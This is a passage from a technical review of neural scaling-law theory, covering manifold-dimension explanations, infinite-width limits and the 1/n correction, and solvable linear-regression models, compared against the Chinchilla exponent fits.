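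The learner has to estimate these polynomials from D noisy examples. Each cell contains about D/N of them. Averaging over D/N noisy values leaves a squared error in proportion to N/D, so the total is about

N^(−2s/d) + N/D.

With plenty of data, only the approximation error matters, and it falls as N^(−2s/d). With limited data, adding cells beyond some point increases the total error because each cell has too few examples. The best N makes the approximation and estimation errors equal, which happens when N grows as D^(d/(2s+d)). The total error then falls as D^(−2s/(2s+d)), a rate that holds only if the model grows with the data.

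The following table shows both rates for s = 2, together with the increase in N or D needed to halve the squared error.

| Variables d | Exponent for N | Increase in N to halve error | Exponent for D | Increase in D to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.4 times | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 20 | 0.20 | 32 times | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 100 | 0.04 | 34 million times | 0.038 | 67 million times |

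A language model's input is a passage of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the network represents each token by hundreds of numbers. With d = 1,000, halving the error would take 2^250, or about 10^75, times as many parameters. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, halving the loss term that depends on model size takes about 7.4 times as many.

A cleverer method than a grid can't remove this problem for every smooth function. *Bounding Global and Local Compression Error of Signal Parameterizations* cites tight lower bounds by Achour and colleagues for approximating standard classes of smooth functions with networks that have piecewise-polynomial activations. But these bounds concern the hardest function in each class. Next-token prediction may be far easier, as the success of language models suggests.

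The N/D term matters for the additive law because it depends on both model size and data size. In the classical formula, a shortage of data hurts larger models more, and Videau and colleagues found an interaction in the same direction in the Farseer runs. But the size of the effect is wrong. At 20 tokens per parameter, N/D is always 1/20, so an estimation error equal to N/D would not shrink as models grew, whereas the model-size and data-size terms of the fitted Chinchilla curve both keep falling. At a fixed model size, N/D would also give a data exponent of 1, about twice the measured values. The classical term is an upper bound, and for these networks it seems to be far above the actual error.

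### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The usual explanation for why networks avoid the worst of these rates is that real data has far fewer degrees of freedom than raw coordinates. Photographs of one object on a turntable may contain a million pixels each, but the turntable's angle determines the whole picture, so the photographs lie along a curve in the space of all images. A curve or surface of this kind is a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which it extends, which is 1 here.

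Sharma and Kaplan argue that a network first maps its inputs to such a manifold and then uses extra parameters to divide it into smaller cells. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many, where d is now the intrinsic dimension. A network built from ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, computes a function made of flat pieces. Within a cell of width h, a flat piece differs from a smooth function by about h², so both the squared error and the cross-entropy above its floor are about h⁴. Since h scales as N^(−1/d), the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

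The same geometry applies to data. Halving the distance between neighbouring training examples takes 2^d times as many examples. If a network simply interpolates between noise-free examples, its exponent for D therefore also scales as 1/d. Rosenfeld writes that Bahri and colleagues later developed this approach into a theory with four regimes.

Sharma and Kaplan call their theory conjectural. A ReLU network can have far more linear pieces than parameters, but it can't adjust them all independently, so Sharma and Kaplan assume that the parameter count N determines the effective number of cells. They also expect 4/d to be a lower bound on the exponent, because a function with special structure can be easier to learn than a generic function on the same manifold.

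Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data, for which they could vary d. They used random teacher networks to compute functions of 2 to 19 inputs, and trained student networks of different sizes to imitate them on unlimited new examples. To measure d, they recorded the activations of each student's last hidden layer for 12,000 inputs and computed the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds μ with probability μ^(−d). So the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, but for only one point in 1,024 in ten dimensions.

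Across the teachers, 4 divided by the fitted exponent was close to the measured d, for both squared error and cross-entropy. When the loss was changed to the p-th power of the error, the exponent followed 2p/d, as the argument requires. Other teachers added together two or three separate functions of different inputs. Their measured dimension was roughly the sum of the parts' dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the part with the largest dimension, because a student can learn each part separately. The exponent therefore exceeded 4/d. A small image classifier on CIFAR-10 also fitted the formula well, although overfitting made its exponent harder to interpret.

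For language models, the exponent was not close to 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan used the exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues, which would equal 4/d if d were 53. In the final layers of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, however, they measured a dimension of at least 90, which makes 4/d at most about 0.044. The fitted exponent is larger, so the inequality still holds. They suggested several possible explanations for the gap, including special structure in text and the way a transformer mixes information between layers.

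Sharma and Kaplan's argument concerns the loss above the floor, whereas the exponent 0.076 describes the raw loss. The gap grows if we use exponents for the loss above the floor instead. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 corresponds to d = 12, and the Farseer runs imply a dimension of about 15 under the additive law and 31 under the coupled law, all far below 90.

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved that transformers satisfy versions of the classical rates. They assume that the inputs lie on a d-dimensional manifold and that the target changes by at most a constant times r^s over a distance r, with s between 0 and 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error is then at most of order N^(−2s/d) for approximation and D^(−2s/(2s+d)) for learning from data. Before they choose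 the best N, their bound has the same N/D term as the grid calculation.

Havrilla and Liao's transformers are quite different from real ones. In the construction for a flat d-dimensional space, each token is represented by only five numbers, and adding attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, makes the network more accurate. The depth depends on d but hardly on the desired accuracy. The theorem about data assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible training error, so it leaves out optimisation error. They proved the theorem for squared error and left cross-entropy for future work.

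The comparison of the theory with language models assumes s = 1, which makes the exponents 2/d for model size and 2/(2+d) for data. The models had 125 million parameters and were trained on web text, database code and simple stories, with the amount of data varied over three orders of magnitude. The observed data exponents were between 0.1 and 0.15, and the predictions from measured dimensions were within 0.02 of them. As expected, the stories had the lowest dimension and the highest exponent.

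This is the best agreement between measured dimensions and language models, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Havrilla and Liao fitted straight lines to the raw loss, which gives lower exponents than fitting the loss above the floor, the quantity the theory describes. If the floor made up half of the loss, correcting for it would roughly double the exponents. They also kept the model size fixed, whereas the formula 2/(2+d) assumes that the model grows with the data. Finally, the observed exponents span only about 0.05, so an error of 0.02 is substantial.

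The size exponent fits less well. Havrilla and Liao usually measured dimensions between 13 and 20. At a typical value of d = 15.6, the predicted exponent, 2/d, is 0.13, while Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076. Havrilla and Liao suggest that the largest models may have been undertrained and that the entropy of text may also affect the measured exponent.

The two teams' dimension estimates for GPT-type models on web text differ by a factor of about six, perhaps partly because they chose their points differently. Sharma and Kaplan took one token from each of 10,000 texts, while Havrilla and Liao took 32 tokens from each document. When Sharma and Kaplan took all their points from a single passage, they got a dimension of only about 7, so the estimate depends heavily on which points are neighbours. In their tests on artificial data, such methods were fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions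 and usually gave values that were too low above that.

The assumed smoothness adds another factor of two:

| Measured dimension | Exponent if 2/d | Exponent if 4/d |
|---|---|---|
| 15.6 (Havrilla and Liao) | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 90 (Sharma and Kaplan) | 0.022 | 0.044 |

A theory that can give any exponent from 0.022 to 0.26 for similar models is hard to refute with a single fitted value. The teacher experiments are more convincing because the experimenters controlled the number of inputs.

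Havrilla and Liao also offer a test that doesn't require measuring d. Eliminating d from their two formulas gives β = α/(1 + α), where α and β are the exponents for model size and data. From Kaplan and colleagues' α of 0.076, this gives a β of 0.071, compared with the fitted 0.095. From the published Chinchilla α of 0.34, it gives 0.25, fairly close to the published β of 0.28. Predicting α from β instead, they print 0.33 for Chinchilla, but their formula gives 0.39.

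The Chinchilla results no longer agree with the formula once the fit is corrected. An α of 0.347 implies a β of 0.26, but the refitted β is 0.37. The formula always makes β smaller than α, as it was in the faulty fit, but the refitted β is slightly larger. Sharma and Kaplan had already noticed that data exponents were slightly larger than size exponents in almost all published measurements, contrary to the classical theory.

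A large d would explain why a power law could hold over such a wide range of model sizes. If d were 53, the models in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, would differ in cell width by only about a quarter. Almost any smooth relation between loss and cell width looks like a power law over such a small change, so the fit is weak evidence about the loss at much smaller cell widths. Sharma and Kaplan mention that the manifold may be thin in some directions, like a pancake. Small models would not resolve the thin directions, but larger models would eventually have to, and then d would rise and the exponent would fall.

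### Data from an infinitely wide network

Another way to get definite rates is to assume that an infinite network generates the data. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) assume that an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with d inputs determines the probability of each binary label. The inputs are random, and a constant K controls how evenly the output weight is spread over the neurons. When K is small, a few neurons have most of the weight.

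The learner is a network with n hidden neurons, so N is about dn. Jeon and Van Roy construct it by sampling n neurons from the infinite network in proportion to their weight, as in Barron's theory. They bound the learner's loss above the floor, averaged over all of training, by the sum of two terms. The first is the information, in nats, that the finite network contains about the infinite one, divided by D. A learner that predicts each example before seeing it has a total extra loss of at most this information, so its average extra loss falls as 1/D. The second term is the error that remains because the network is finite.

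For this example the bound is

dK ln(1 + n/K) × [ln(36eDK) + (2/d) ln(2n)] / (2D) + 3K/n.

The factor K ln(1 + n/K) is roughly the number of different neurons in the sample. A few neurons carry much of the weight, so random draws often repeat them. With K = 100, a sample of 10,000 contains about 460 different neurons. The learner therefore has fewer quantities to estimate than its parameter count suggests, and the estimation term grows only logarithmically with width. The next table gives the two terms in nats for d = 10 and K = 100.

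| Width n | Examples D | Estimation term | Approximation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 0.088 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 0.006 | 0.030 |

Making the network ten times wider raises the estimation term by about 50%. The term would rise tenfold under the classical N/D form and would not change under the additive law.

Jeon and Van Roy then take compute to be proportional to N × D and choose the N that minimises the bound. Up to logarithmic factors, both N and D should grow as the square root of compute, so D should be nearly proportional to N, which they note agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. They also conjecture that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. This matters because the minimum of a loose bound may be far from the minimum of the real loss. The learner in the theorem performs perfect Bayesian inference,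 weighing every possible finite network by the evidence for it, so there is no optimisation error.

The bound and the refitted Chinchilla law agree on the data rule, but any two equal exponents would produce it. Both terms in the bound fall with an exponent of about 1, while the refitted Chinchilla exponents are 0.35 and 0.37. Even the classical formula N^(−2s/d) + N/D comes close to the same rule when d is large. For s = 2 and d = 100, the optimal N grows as compute to the power 0.49, although the error hardly falls.

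Jeon and Van Roy's result gives a power-law bound on the gap between a finite network and an infinite one, at least when the infinite network generated the data. However, their infinite network is the source of the labels, whereas the infinite-width limit is what trained networks approach as they widen, and that limit may predict the data badly.

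## The infinite-width limit and the one-over-width correction

Two networks of the same width make different predictions after identical training if they start from different random weights. As the networks widen, these differences shrink and both networks approach the infinite-width limit. According to a well-known argument, the gap between a network's loss and the infinite-width loss is about 1/n, where n is the width, regardless of the data or task. If this argument applied to language models, it would explain a power law without relying on any property of text.

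### What each limit keeps fixed

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and the output

f(x) = (1/√n) × the sum over all neurons i of a_i φ(w_i·x).

Here x is the input, w_i and a_i are the input and output weights of neuron i, and φ is the activation function. Suppose that training adjusts only the output weights. A gradient step on a training example x′ then changes the prediction on x in proportion to the error on x′ multiplied by

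K(x, x′) = the average over all neurons i of φ(w_i·x) φ(w_i·x′).

Training the input weights adds a similar average. The function K is the neural tangent kernel, and it determines how much a correction at x′ changes the output at x.

Because K is an average over n neurons with random weights, it approaches a fixed value as n grows, with random deviations of order 1/√n. Training hardly changes it, since each neuron barely moves under this scaling. In the kernel limit, K is therefore the same for every random initialisation and at every moment of training. The network becomes a linear model, and theorists can compute its predictions without training it. For squared error, the fully trained prediction on x, averaged over initialisations, is

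k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y,

where K is now the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training example, and y lists the labels.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) cover both limits in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* by writing the factor in front of the sum as 1/(γn). A constant γ gives the feature-learning limit. If γ shrinks as 1/√n, the factor becomes 1/√n, which gives the kernel limit. They scale the learning rate so that predictions change at a rate independent of n and γ, while the inputs to the neurons change at a rate proportional to γ.

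In the feature-learning limit, K changes during training but follows the same path for every initialisation. Each neuron in a layer behaves like an independent draw from a common distribution, which training reshapes. Widening the network adds more draws without changing the distribution.

Theorists call this the mean-field limit. According to the forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, several groups worked it out around 2018, at first only for networks with two layers. Greg Yang and Edward Hu later classified the possible large-width limits of deep networks. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) credits them with the maximal-update scaling, under which weights change as much as they can without making the network become unstable. *PLoP* (2025) defines it as the scaling that keeps both the activations and their change per gradient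 step of order one as width grows. Practitioners use this scaling because a learning rate tuned on a narrow network often works on a wide one.

### Why the loss gap should be 1/n

The argument comes from Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. With the averaging written out, it goes as follows:

1. Fix the training set and the training time. The prediction of a network of width n is f + δ, where f is the prediction of the infinitely wide network and δ depends on the random initial weights.
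2. The variance of δ is proportional to 1/n, so δ is typically of size 1/√n. Positive and negative deviations mostly cancel, and the average of δ over initialisations is only of order 1/n.
3. The loss ℓ is a smooth function of the prediction, so ℓ(f + δ) = ℓ(f) + ℓ′(f)δ + ½ℓ″(f)δ² + further terms.
4. Averaged over initialisations, both δ and δ² are of order 1/n. The average loss therefore differs from that of the limit by c/n for some constant c.

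Suppose the correct answer is 1, the infinitely wide network predicts 0.8, and a network of width n predicts either 0.8 + 1/√n or 0.8 − 1/√n with equal probability. The squared error of the infinitely wide network is 0.04.

| Width n | Possible predictions | Their squared errors | Average | Gap to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.01 and 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 and 0.79 | 0.0361 and 0.0441 | 0.0401 | 0.0001 |

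The average gap is exactly 1/n, although each network on its own differs from the limit by much more.

Higher orders of the expansion add terms in 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. These are all integer powers of the width n, so the expansion can't produce an exponent of 0.35 or 0.7.

The 1/n correction also requires the loss to be smooth at the infinite-width limit. If the loss were the absolute error and the infinite network were exactly right, the average loss at width n would be the average size of δ, which is of order 1/√n. The exponent would be 0.5 instead of 1 because the absolute value has a kink at zero.

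The argument doesn't determine the sign of c, so a network may get worse as it widens. The gap is measured from the loss of an infinitely wide network trained on the same data, and that loss may itself be high. In the fitted curve, it corresponds to E + B/D^β, not the floor E.

Bahri and colleagues made the argument for the kernel limit, and Bordelon and Pehlevan extended it to the feature-learning limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan showed that the probability of any particular set of kernels and predictions, across random initialisations, is proportional to e^(nS), where n is the width and S doesn't depend on n. Near its peak S is roughly quadratic, so the distribution is close to a bell curve with variance proportional to 1/n. Averages can therefore be expanded in whole powers of 1/n, as in the kernel limit, even when features change a great deal. In their experiments, networks with stronger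 feature learning were closer to their own infinite-width limit. The 1/n term described simple tasks well, but higher-order terms also seemed to matter for larger training sets and more realistic tasks.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives an exact result for a simpler model, a network whose hidden layer stays random while regression fits the output weights. The width n, the number of inputs d and the number of examples grow in proportion. With the best regularisation, the gap between the loss at width n and the loss at infinite width is of order d/n.

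At fixed depth, a gap of 1/n scales as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of parameters, so halving the gap takes four times as many parameters. If depth grows in proportion to width, the gap scales as N^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many.

The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 is close to one third, but the argument may not explain it. The argument holds depth fixed, and adding layers may change the constant c as well as N. It also takes n to infinity while the training set stays the same, so n eventually far exceeds D. Language models train on far more tokens than they have units of width. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a width of 1,600 would train on 30 billion tokens, or about 19 million for each unit of width.

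### Four regimes

Bahri and colleagues treat 1/n scaling as one of four cases. They call scaling variance-limited when one resource is small and fixed, and the loss approaches a limit set by that resource as the other grows. Random fluctuations cause the remaining gap between the loss and its limit. They call scaling resolution-limited when one resource is effectively infinite, and the loss depends on how finely the other can resolve the target.

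| Regime | What grows | What stays fixed | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-limited, width | n | A small training set | 1 in n |
| Variance-limited, data | D | A small model | 1 in D |
| Resolution-limited, size | N | A very large training set | Depends on the data |
| Resolution-limited, data | D | A very large model | Depends on the data |

The argument for 1/D is similar to the one for 1/n. The loss on D random examples differs from the expected loss on new data by a random amount with variance of order 1/D. If the trained model changes smoothly with this difference, the test loss is within order 1/D of its limit. Kaplan and colleagues had assumed the same 1/D behaviour when they designed their combined formula.

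To test the width prediction, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers, of widths from 64 to 11,585, on only 100 images. They used plain gradient descent for 100 to 500 steps, subtracted an estimate of the infinite-width loss, and averaged over 50 initialisations. The remaining loss fell as 1/n across several image data sets and for different activation and loss functions. To test the data prediction, they trained networks with only about 1,000 parameters, such as fully connected ones with layers of width 8, on much larger training sets, and found that the gap fell as 1/D.

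The way they estimated the infinite-width loss weakens the width test somewhat. For each initialisation, they also trained a linearised copy of the network with the same width and starting weights, and subtracted its loss. The copy's kernel deviates from the infinite-width kernel in the same random way as the original's. The subtraction therefore largely removes the loss due to a randomly imperfect starting kernel, and leaves mainly the effect of the kernel changing during training. Theory predicts 1/n scaling for both effects, but the experiment mostly tests the second.

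Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, increased the width of networks trained on small datasets, and the amount of data for small models, using the small-image datasets CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They found both exponents to be about 0.5 and could not reproduce the value of 1. They suspect differences in learning rates and initialisation. They also used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and followed each run to its lowest test loss instead of stopping after a set number of steps. If the exponent is universal, it should not depend on such choices, at least at large enough widths.

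To study the resolution-limited regimes, Bahri and colleagues trained a large image classifier, a 28-layer residual network, on different amounts of data, and 10-layer residual networks of different widths on full data sets. The exponents were mostly below 1 and varied between data sets. Like Sharma and Kaplan, they explain the exponents by the dimension of the data manifold. Merging the 100 classes of an image data set into fewer, broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, but adding random noise to the images changed it strongly. The data exponent increased with network width up to a certain width, then stayed the same.

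Bahri and colleagues also found all four regimes in a linear model they could solve, in which the student uses only a random selection of the teacher's features. In this model, the variance-limited gap scales as 1/N instead of 1/√N because each feature has only one parameter.

Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regimes closer to how people train networks in practice. So they don't use the universal exponent to explain the language-model fits, and those who cite 1/n to explain them go further than the original argument.

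### When finite width starts to matter

The 1/n law describes the effect of increasing the width n at a fixed amount of data. A developer with a network of fixed width may instead want to know how much data it takes before the width becomes a limitation. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2022) studies this in networks that learn a polynomial function of points on a sphere. For this task, the squared error of the infinitely wide network in the kernel limit falls as 1/D², where D is the number of training examples. A finite network has an additional error of order 1/n from its random initial weights. Ignoring constants, the two errors are equal when D is about √n, which is roughly 32 examples for a width of 1,000. Raising this threshold tenfold takes a hundred times the width.

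They checked this by training 400 networks for each setting, from 20 random training sets and 20 initialisations. Ensembling, which averages the predictions of networks that differ only in their initialisation, removes the variance. They defined the threshold as the value of D at which ensembling halves the error, and it grew roughly as √n. Beyond the threshold, the error of a single network levels off while that of the infinite network keeps falling. Stronger feature learning delayed this levelling off, and over a middle range of D the feature-learning networks did better than the infinite-width kernel.

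The square root is specific to this task. If the infinite network's error fell only as D^(−1/2), the threshold would be near n² examples by the same comparison. On a harder task with a slower learning curve, a narrow network should therefore be adequate up to a larger number of examples, if variance were the only problem.

Experiments on realistic tasks show the opposite. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image classifiers and transformers of many widths under the maximal-update scaling. Most of their runs used each example only once or a few times. Early in training, all sufficiently wide networks had nearly the same loss and made nearly the same predictions on individual test inputs. Their internal representations matched as well, including the attention patterns of the transformers. The narrower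 networks then fell behind one after another, the narrowest first. The width that was enough for a whole training run depended on the task:

| Task | Training | Width close to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (small synthetic photographs) | One pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | Four passes | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | One pass | About 4,000 |

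They used the widest network they could train as a stand-in for the infinite one. The agreement is good evidence that a feature-learning limit exists and that real networks follow it for a while.

Variance explains only part of why the narrow networks fall behind. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks reduces variance, and the average did better than a single narrow network but remained well behind a single wide one. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues call the remaining gap the bias of narrow networks, and it was larger on harder tasks. Because bias dominates variance in these networks, the threshold calculation for polynomials doesn't apply to them.

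They traced the bias to the kernel in a simple case where features stay fixed. The kernel splits the target into independent components, and the error in each component shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the component's eigenvalue. Narrow and wide networks had almost the same eigenvalues, but in narrow networks more of the target belonged to components with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. The kernels of trained image classifiers showed the same pattern.

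Ghosh and colleagues saw something similar in small transformers. They split the improvement from each training step into the part due to the 60 most important directions in each layer and the part due to the rest. The leading directions provided most of the improvement, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. Extra width helped in the remaining directions, mainly late in training.

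A bias can be compatible with the 1/n law, because the kernel's average also shifts by an amount of order 1/n. But Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues found that width exponents late in training differ clearly from 1, and they conclude that an expansion around the infinite-width limit no longer describes such networks well.

As they point out, their evidence for the limit holds at a fixed training time. In compute-optimal training, larger models train for longer. If D grows in proportion to N, doubling the width at fixed depth quadruples the number of training tokens. Wider networks follow the limit for longer but also have to train for longer, so it isn't clear whether they still follow it at the end of training. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) likewise describes the limit with fixed batch size and number of steps as too optimistic when the data is large compared with the model.

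### Data exponents at finite and infinite width

If real networks were close to the kernel limit, they would also have its data exponent, which theorists can compute. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared the two on the task of telling dogs from horses in small synthetic photographs. They used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and the scaling that leads to the kernel limit. They measured the share of misclassified test images for three models:

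| Model | Data exponent | Reduction in error from 1,000 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the untrained finite network | 0.185 | 3.6 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 4.4 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 8.3 times |

Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, still well above the kernel's. The advantage also persisted under changes in the learning rate and the optimiser. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first reduced its error and then increased it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. A second task, with widths up to 4,096, showed the increase more clearly. The constant c in the 1/n law can thus have the sign that makes error increase as the network widens towards its limit.

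Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran also used the kernel of a trained network as a fixed kernel. This kernel kept improving as the network trained on more examples. When they froze the kernel after training on a fixed number of examples, its data exponent remained below that of a real network. Features learned once from a limited sample therefore don't explain all of the real network's advantage.

These results also restrict where the 1/n law can hold. As D grows, the trained network's error falls faster than the kernel's, so at any fixed width the relative gap between them widens. If the exponents stay different, the width needed to come within, say, 10 per cent of the kernel's error must grow with the training set. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran note that the equivalence with the kernel applies when width is much larger than the number of examples, whereas in nearly all natural tasks it is much smaller.

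Nikolaou and colleagues looked for the width at which feature learning fades under a standard initialisation. They measured how much the kernel's overall size grows during training relative to its initial value. This ratio began to fall at widths of about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The inner layers of large language models are more than ten times as wide, so Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that kernel-like behaviour might affect these models too. But their training sets were small, and the vastly larger ones used for language models should push the transition to much greater widths.

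Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, found much closer agreement between finite and infinite networks. They trained fully connected networks with hidden layers of width 30, again with the scaling that leads to the kernel limit, on MNIST, CIFAR and the task of estimating a particle's energy from simulated detector data. For each training-set size, they trained 150 networks and compared the average squared error with the exact infinite-width prediction. Both the losses and the data exponents were similar, despite the small width.

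Architecture could explain much of the difference. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) analyses networks in which the number of examples is comparable to the width. In fully connected networks, the main effect of finite width is to multiply the whole kernel by a single number Q. Q cancels in the average prediction, k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, because it multiplies k(x) and divides K⁻¹, so mostly the variance changes. In convolutional networks, the correction also alters the spatial structure of the kernel, which changes the average prediction as well. This would help explain why the fully connected networks of Elsharkawy and colleagues resemble their infinite-width limit more closely than the convolutional networks of Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran do.

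Variance alone flattened the learning curves of the fully connected networks that learned polynomials. On images, the infinite-width error falls far more slowly with D, so variance probably dominates only at much larger D. Elsharkawy and colleagues also found that the spread in loss between initialisations shrank about as fast as the average loss, so its relative importance didn't grow with more data.

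The difficulty of the task may matter too. In the model from *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024), feature learning improves the exponent for training time only when the target is too complex for the initial kernel to represent with weights of finite total size. For easier targets, it lowers the loss without changing the exponent. Task difficulty can't be the full explanation, because Bordelon and colleagues find that real image tasks are usually hard in this sense, which would include MNIST and CIFAR. Feature learning should then have improved the exponents of Elsharkawy and colleagues' networks too, unless it was too weak to have much effect.

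The two studies also measured error differently. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran counted wrong answers on a task with two classes, whereas Elsharkawy and colleagues measured squared error, on ten classes for MNIST. Many wrong answers can become correct with only a small change in squared error, so the exponents may differ even for the same network. Training both architectures on the same images and scoring them the same way would show how much of the disagreement is due to architecture.

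## Solvable models that produce fractional exponents

The expansion around infinite width contains only whole powers of 1/n, whereas the exponents fitted to language models are around 0.35. Fractional exponents appear in a much simpler model, linear regression on infinitely many features of decreasing importance. Theorists can solve this model almost completely, and its exponents depend on how quickly feature importance falls.

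### Adding up the missing features

Suppose each input consists of infinitely many independent features with mean zero, and feature k has variance k^(-a). These variances are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, and their ordered list is called the spectrum. The target is a weighted sum of all the features plus some noise. The weights have typical size 1, so feature k contributes about k^(-a) to the variance of the target. The exponent a must be greater than 1 for the total variance to be finite.

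Consider a model that uses the first N features perfectly, with one parameter for each, and ignores the rest. Its squared error above the floor is the sum of the contributions it misses:

(N+1)^(-a) + (N+2)^(-a) + … ≈ N^(-(a−1))/(a−1).

For a = 1.5 this tail is about 2N^(-1/2), which is 0.2 at N = 100 and 0.02 at N = 10,000. The error falls slowly because so many features are missing, even though each contributes very little (feature 101 contributes only 0.001). By choosing a, we can get any positive exponent, including 0.35.

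A real network is not given the most important features in advance. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, therefore gave the model N random mixtures of all the features instead of the N most important ones. They proved that the approximation error is still of order N^(-(a−1)), so random mixing changes the constant but not the exponent.

### The data term and the missing variance

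Lin and colleagues trained this model with one pass of stochastic gradient descent, taking one step per example. With step size γ, each step reduces the error in feature k by a fraction of about γk^(-a), so learning that feature takes about k^a/γ steps. After D examples, the model has learned roughly the first D^(1/a) features, and the tail beyond them is of order D^(-(a−1)/a).

For a = 1.5 the data exponent is 1/3. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples are enough to learn 100 features and a million examples are enough for 10,000. Reducing the tail from 0.2 to 0.02 therefore takes 1,000 times as much data but only 100 times as many parameters. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the expected loss is

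σ² + N^(-(a−1)) + D^(-(a−1)/a),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This has the form of the Chinchilla law, with σ² as the floor.

Classical theory adds a variance term of about N/D, because noise in the examples disturbs every fitted weight. Lin and colleagues found a smaller variance of min(N, D^(1/a))/D for one-pass training, which fits little of the noise in features it hasn't yet learned. With 10,000 parameters (N), 1,000 examples (D) and a = 1.5, the classical term is 10 and theirs is 0.1.

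The smaller variance term never changes the exponents. If N is below D^(1/a), then D is above N^a, so the variance, N/D, is less than the size term, N^(-(a−1)). If N is larger, the variance is D^(1/a)/D, which is the same power of D as the data term, multiplied by about γ, so a fit can't separate the two. Lin and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens in language models, which usually see their data only once or a few times. They point out that the simple law failed when Muennighoff and colleagues trained language models for up to seven passes over the same data.

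Lin and colleagues also simulated the model and fitted its losses with the Huber procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues used. For a = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for size and 0.34 for data, against theoretical values of 0.50 and 0.33. For a = 2, they were 1.07 and 0.49, against 1.00 and 0.50. The standard fit therefore recovers the exponents to within about 8 per cent in a setting where the power law is the true rate of convergence.

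### Comparison with the Chinchilla exponents

Setting a = 1.34 matches the published Chinchilla exponent for parameters and leaves nothing to adjust for data.

| | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, a = 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The prediction for data is close to the published value but well below the refitted one. It comes from the formula β = α/(1 + α), which Havrilla and Liao also derived from the dimension of the data manifold, so the comparison can't distinguish the two theories, and the refit is equally strong evidence against both. The regression model also predicts that the best model size grows as C^(1/(a+1)), or C^0.43, where C is training compute, compared with C^0.51 in the refit.

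Dropping the assumption that all the weights have a similar size doesn't let the model match both measured exponents. Suppose that feature k contributes k^(-b) to the variance of the target, with b separate from a. A larger b makes the task easier because the target depends less on the minor features. Lin and colleagues found that when b is at most a, the exponents are b−1 for parameters and (b−1)/a for data. When b is between a and a+1, the best step size gives a data exponent of (b−1)/b. Matching the measured parameter exponent requires b = 1.35, which limits the data exponent to at most 0.26 for every a that these results cover.

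### Early and late corrections to infinite width

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, used a similar model to study how the gap to infinite width changes during training. The model's features are those of the infinite-width kernel, and a network of width n has n random mixtures of them. Each mixture has one trainable weight, so width equals the number of parameters in this model.

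Early in training, the finite and infinite networks have both learned only a few leading features, which n mixtures are more than enough to represent. The networks differ mainly because the finite kernel is an average over n random mixtures, which produces a gap of order 1/n, as in the expansion around infinite width. Late in training, the finite network has learned all it can with its n directions, while the infinite one continues to learn. The gap is then the tail beyond feature n, which falls as n^(-(b−1)).

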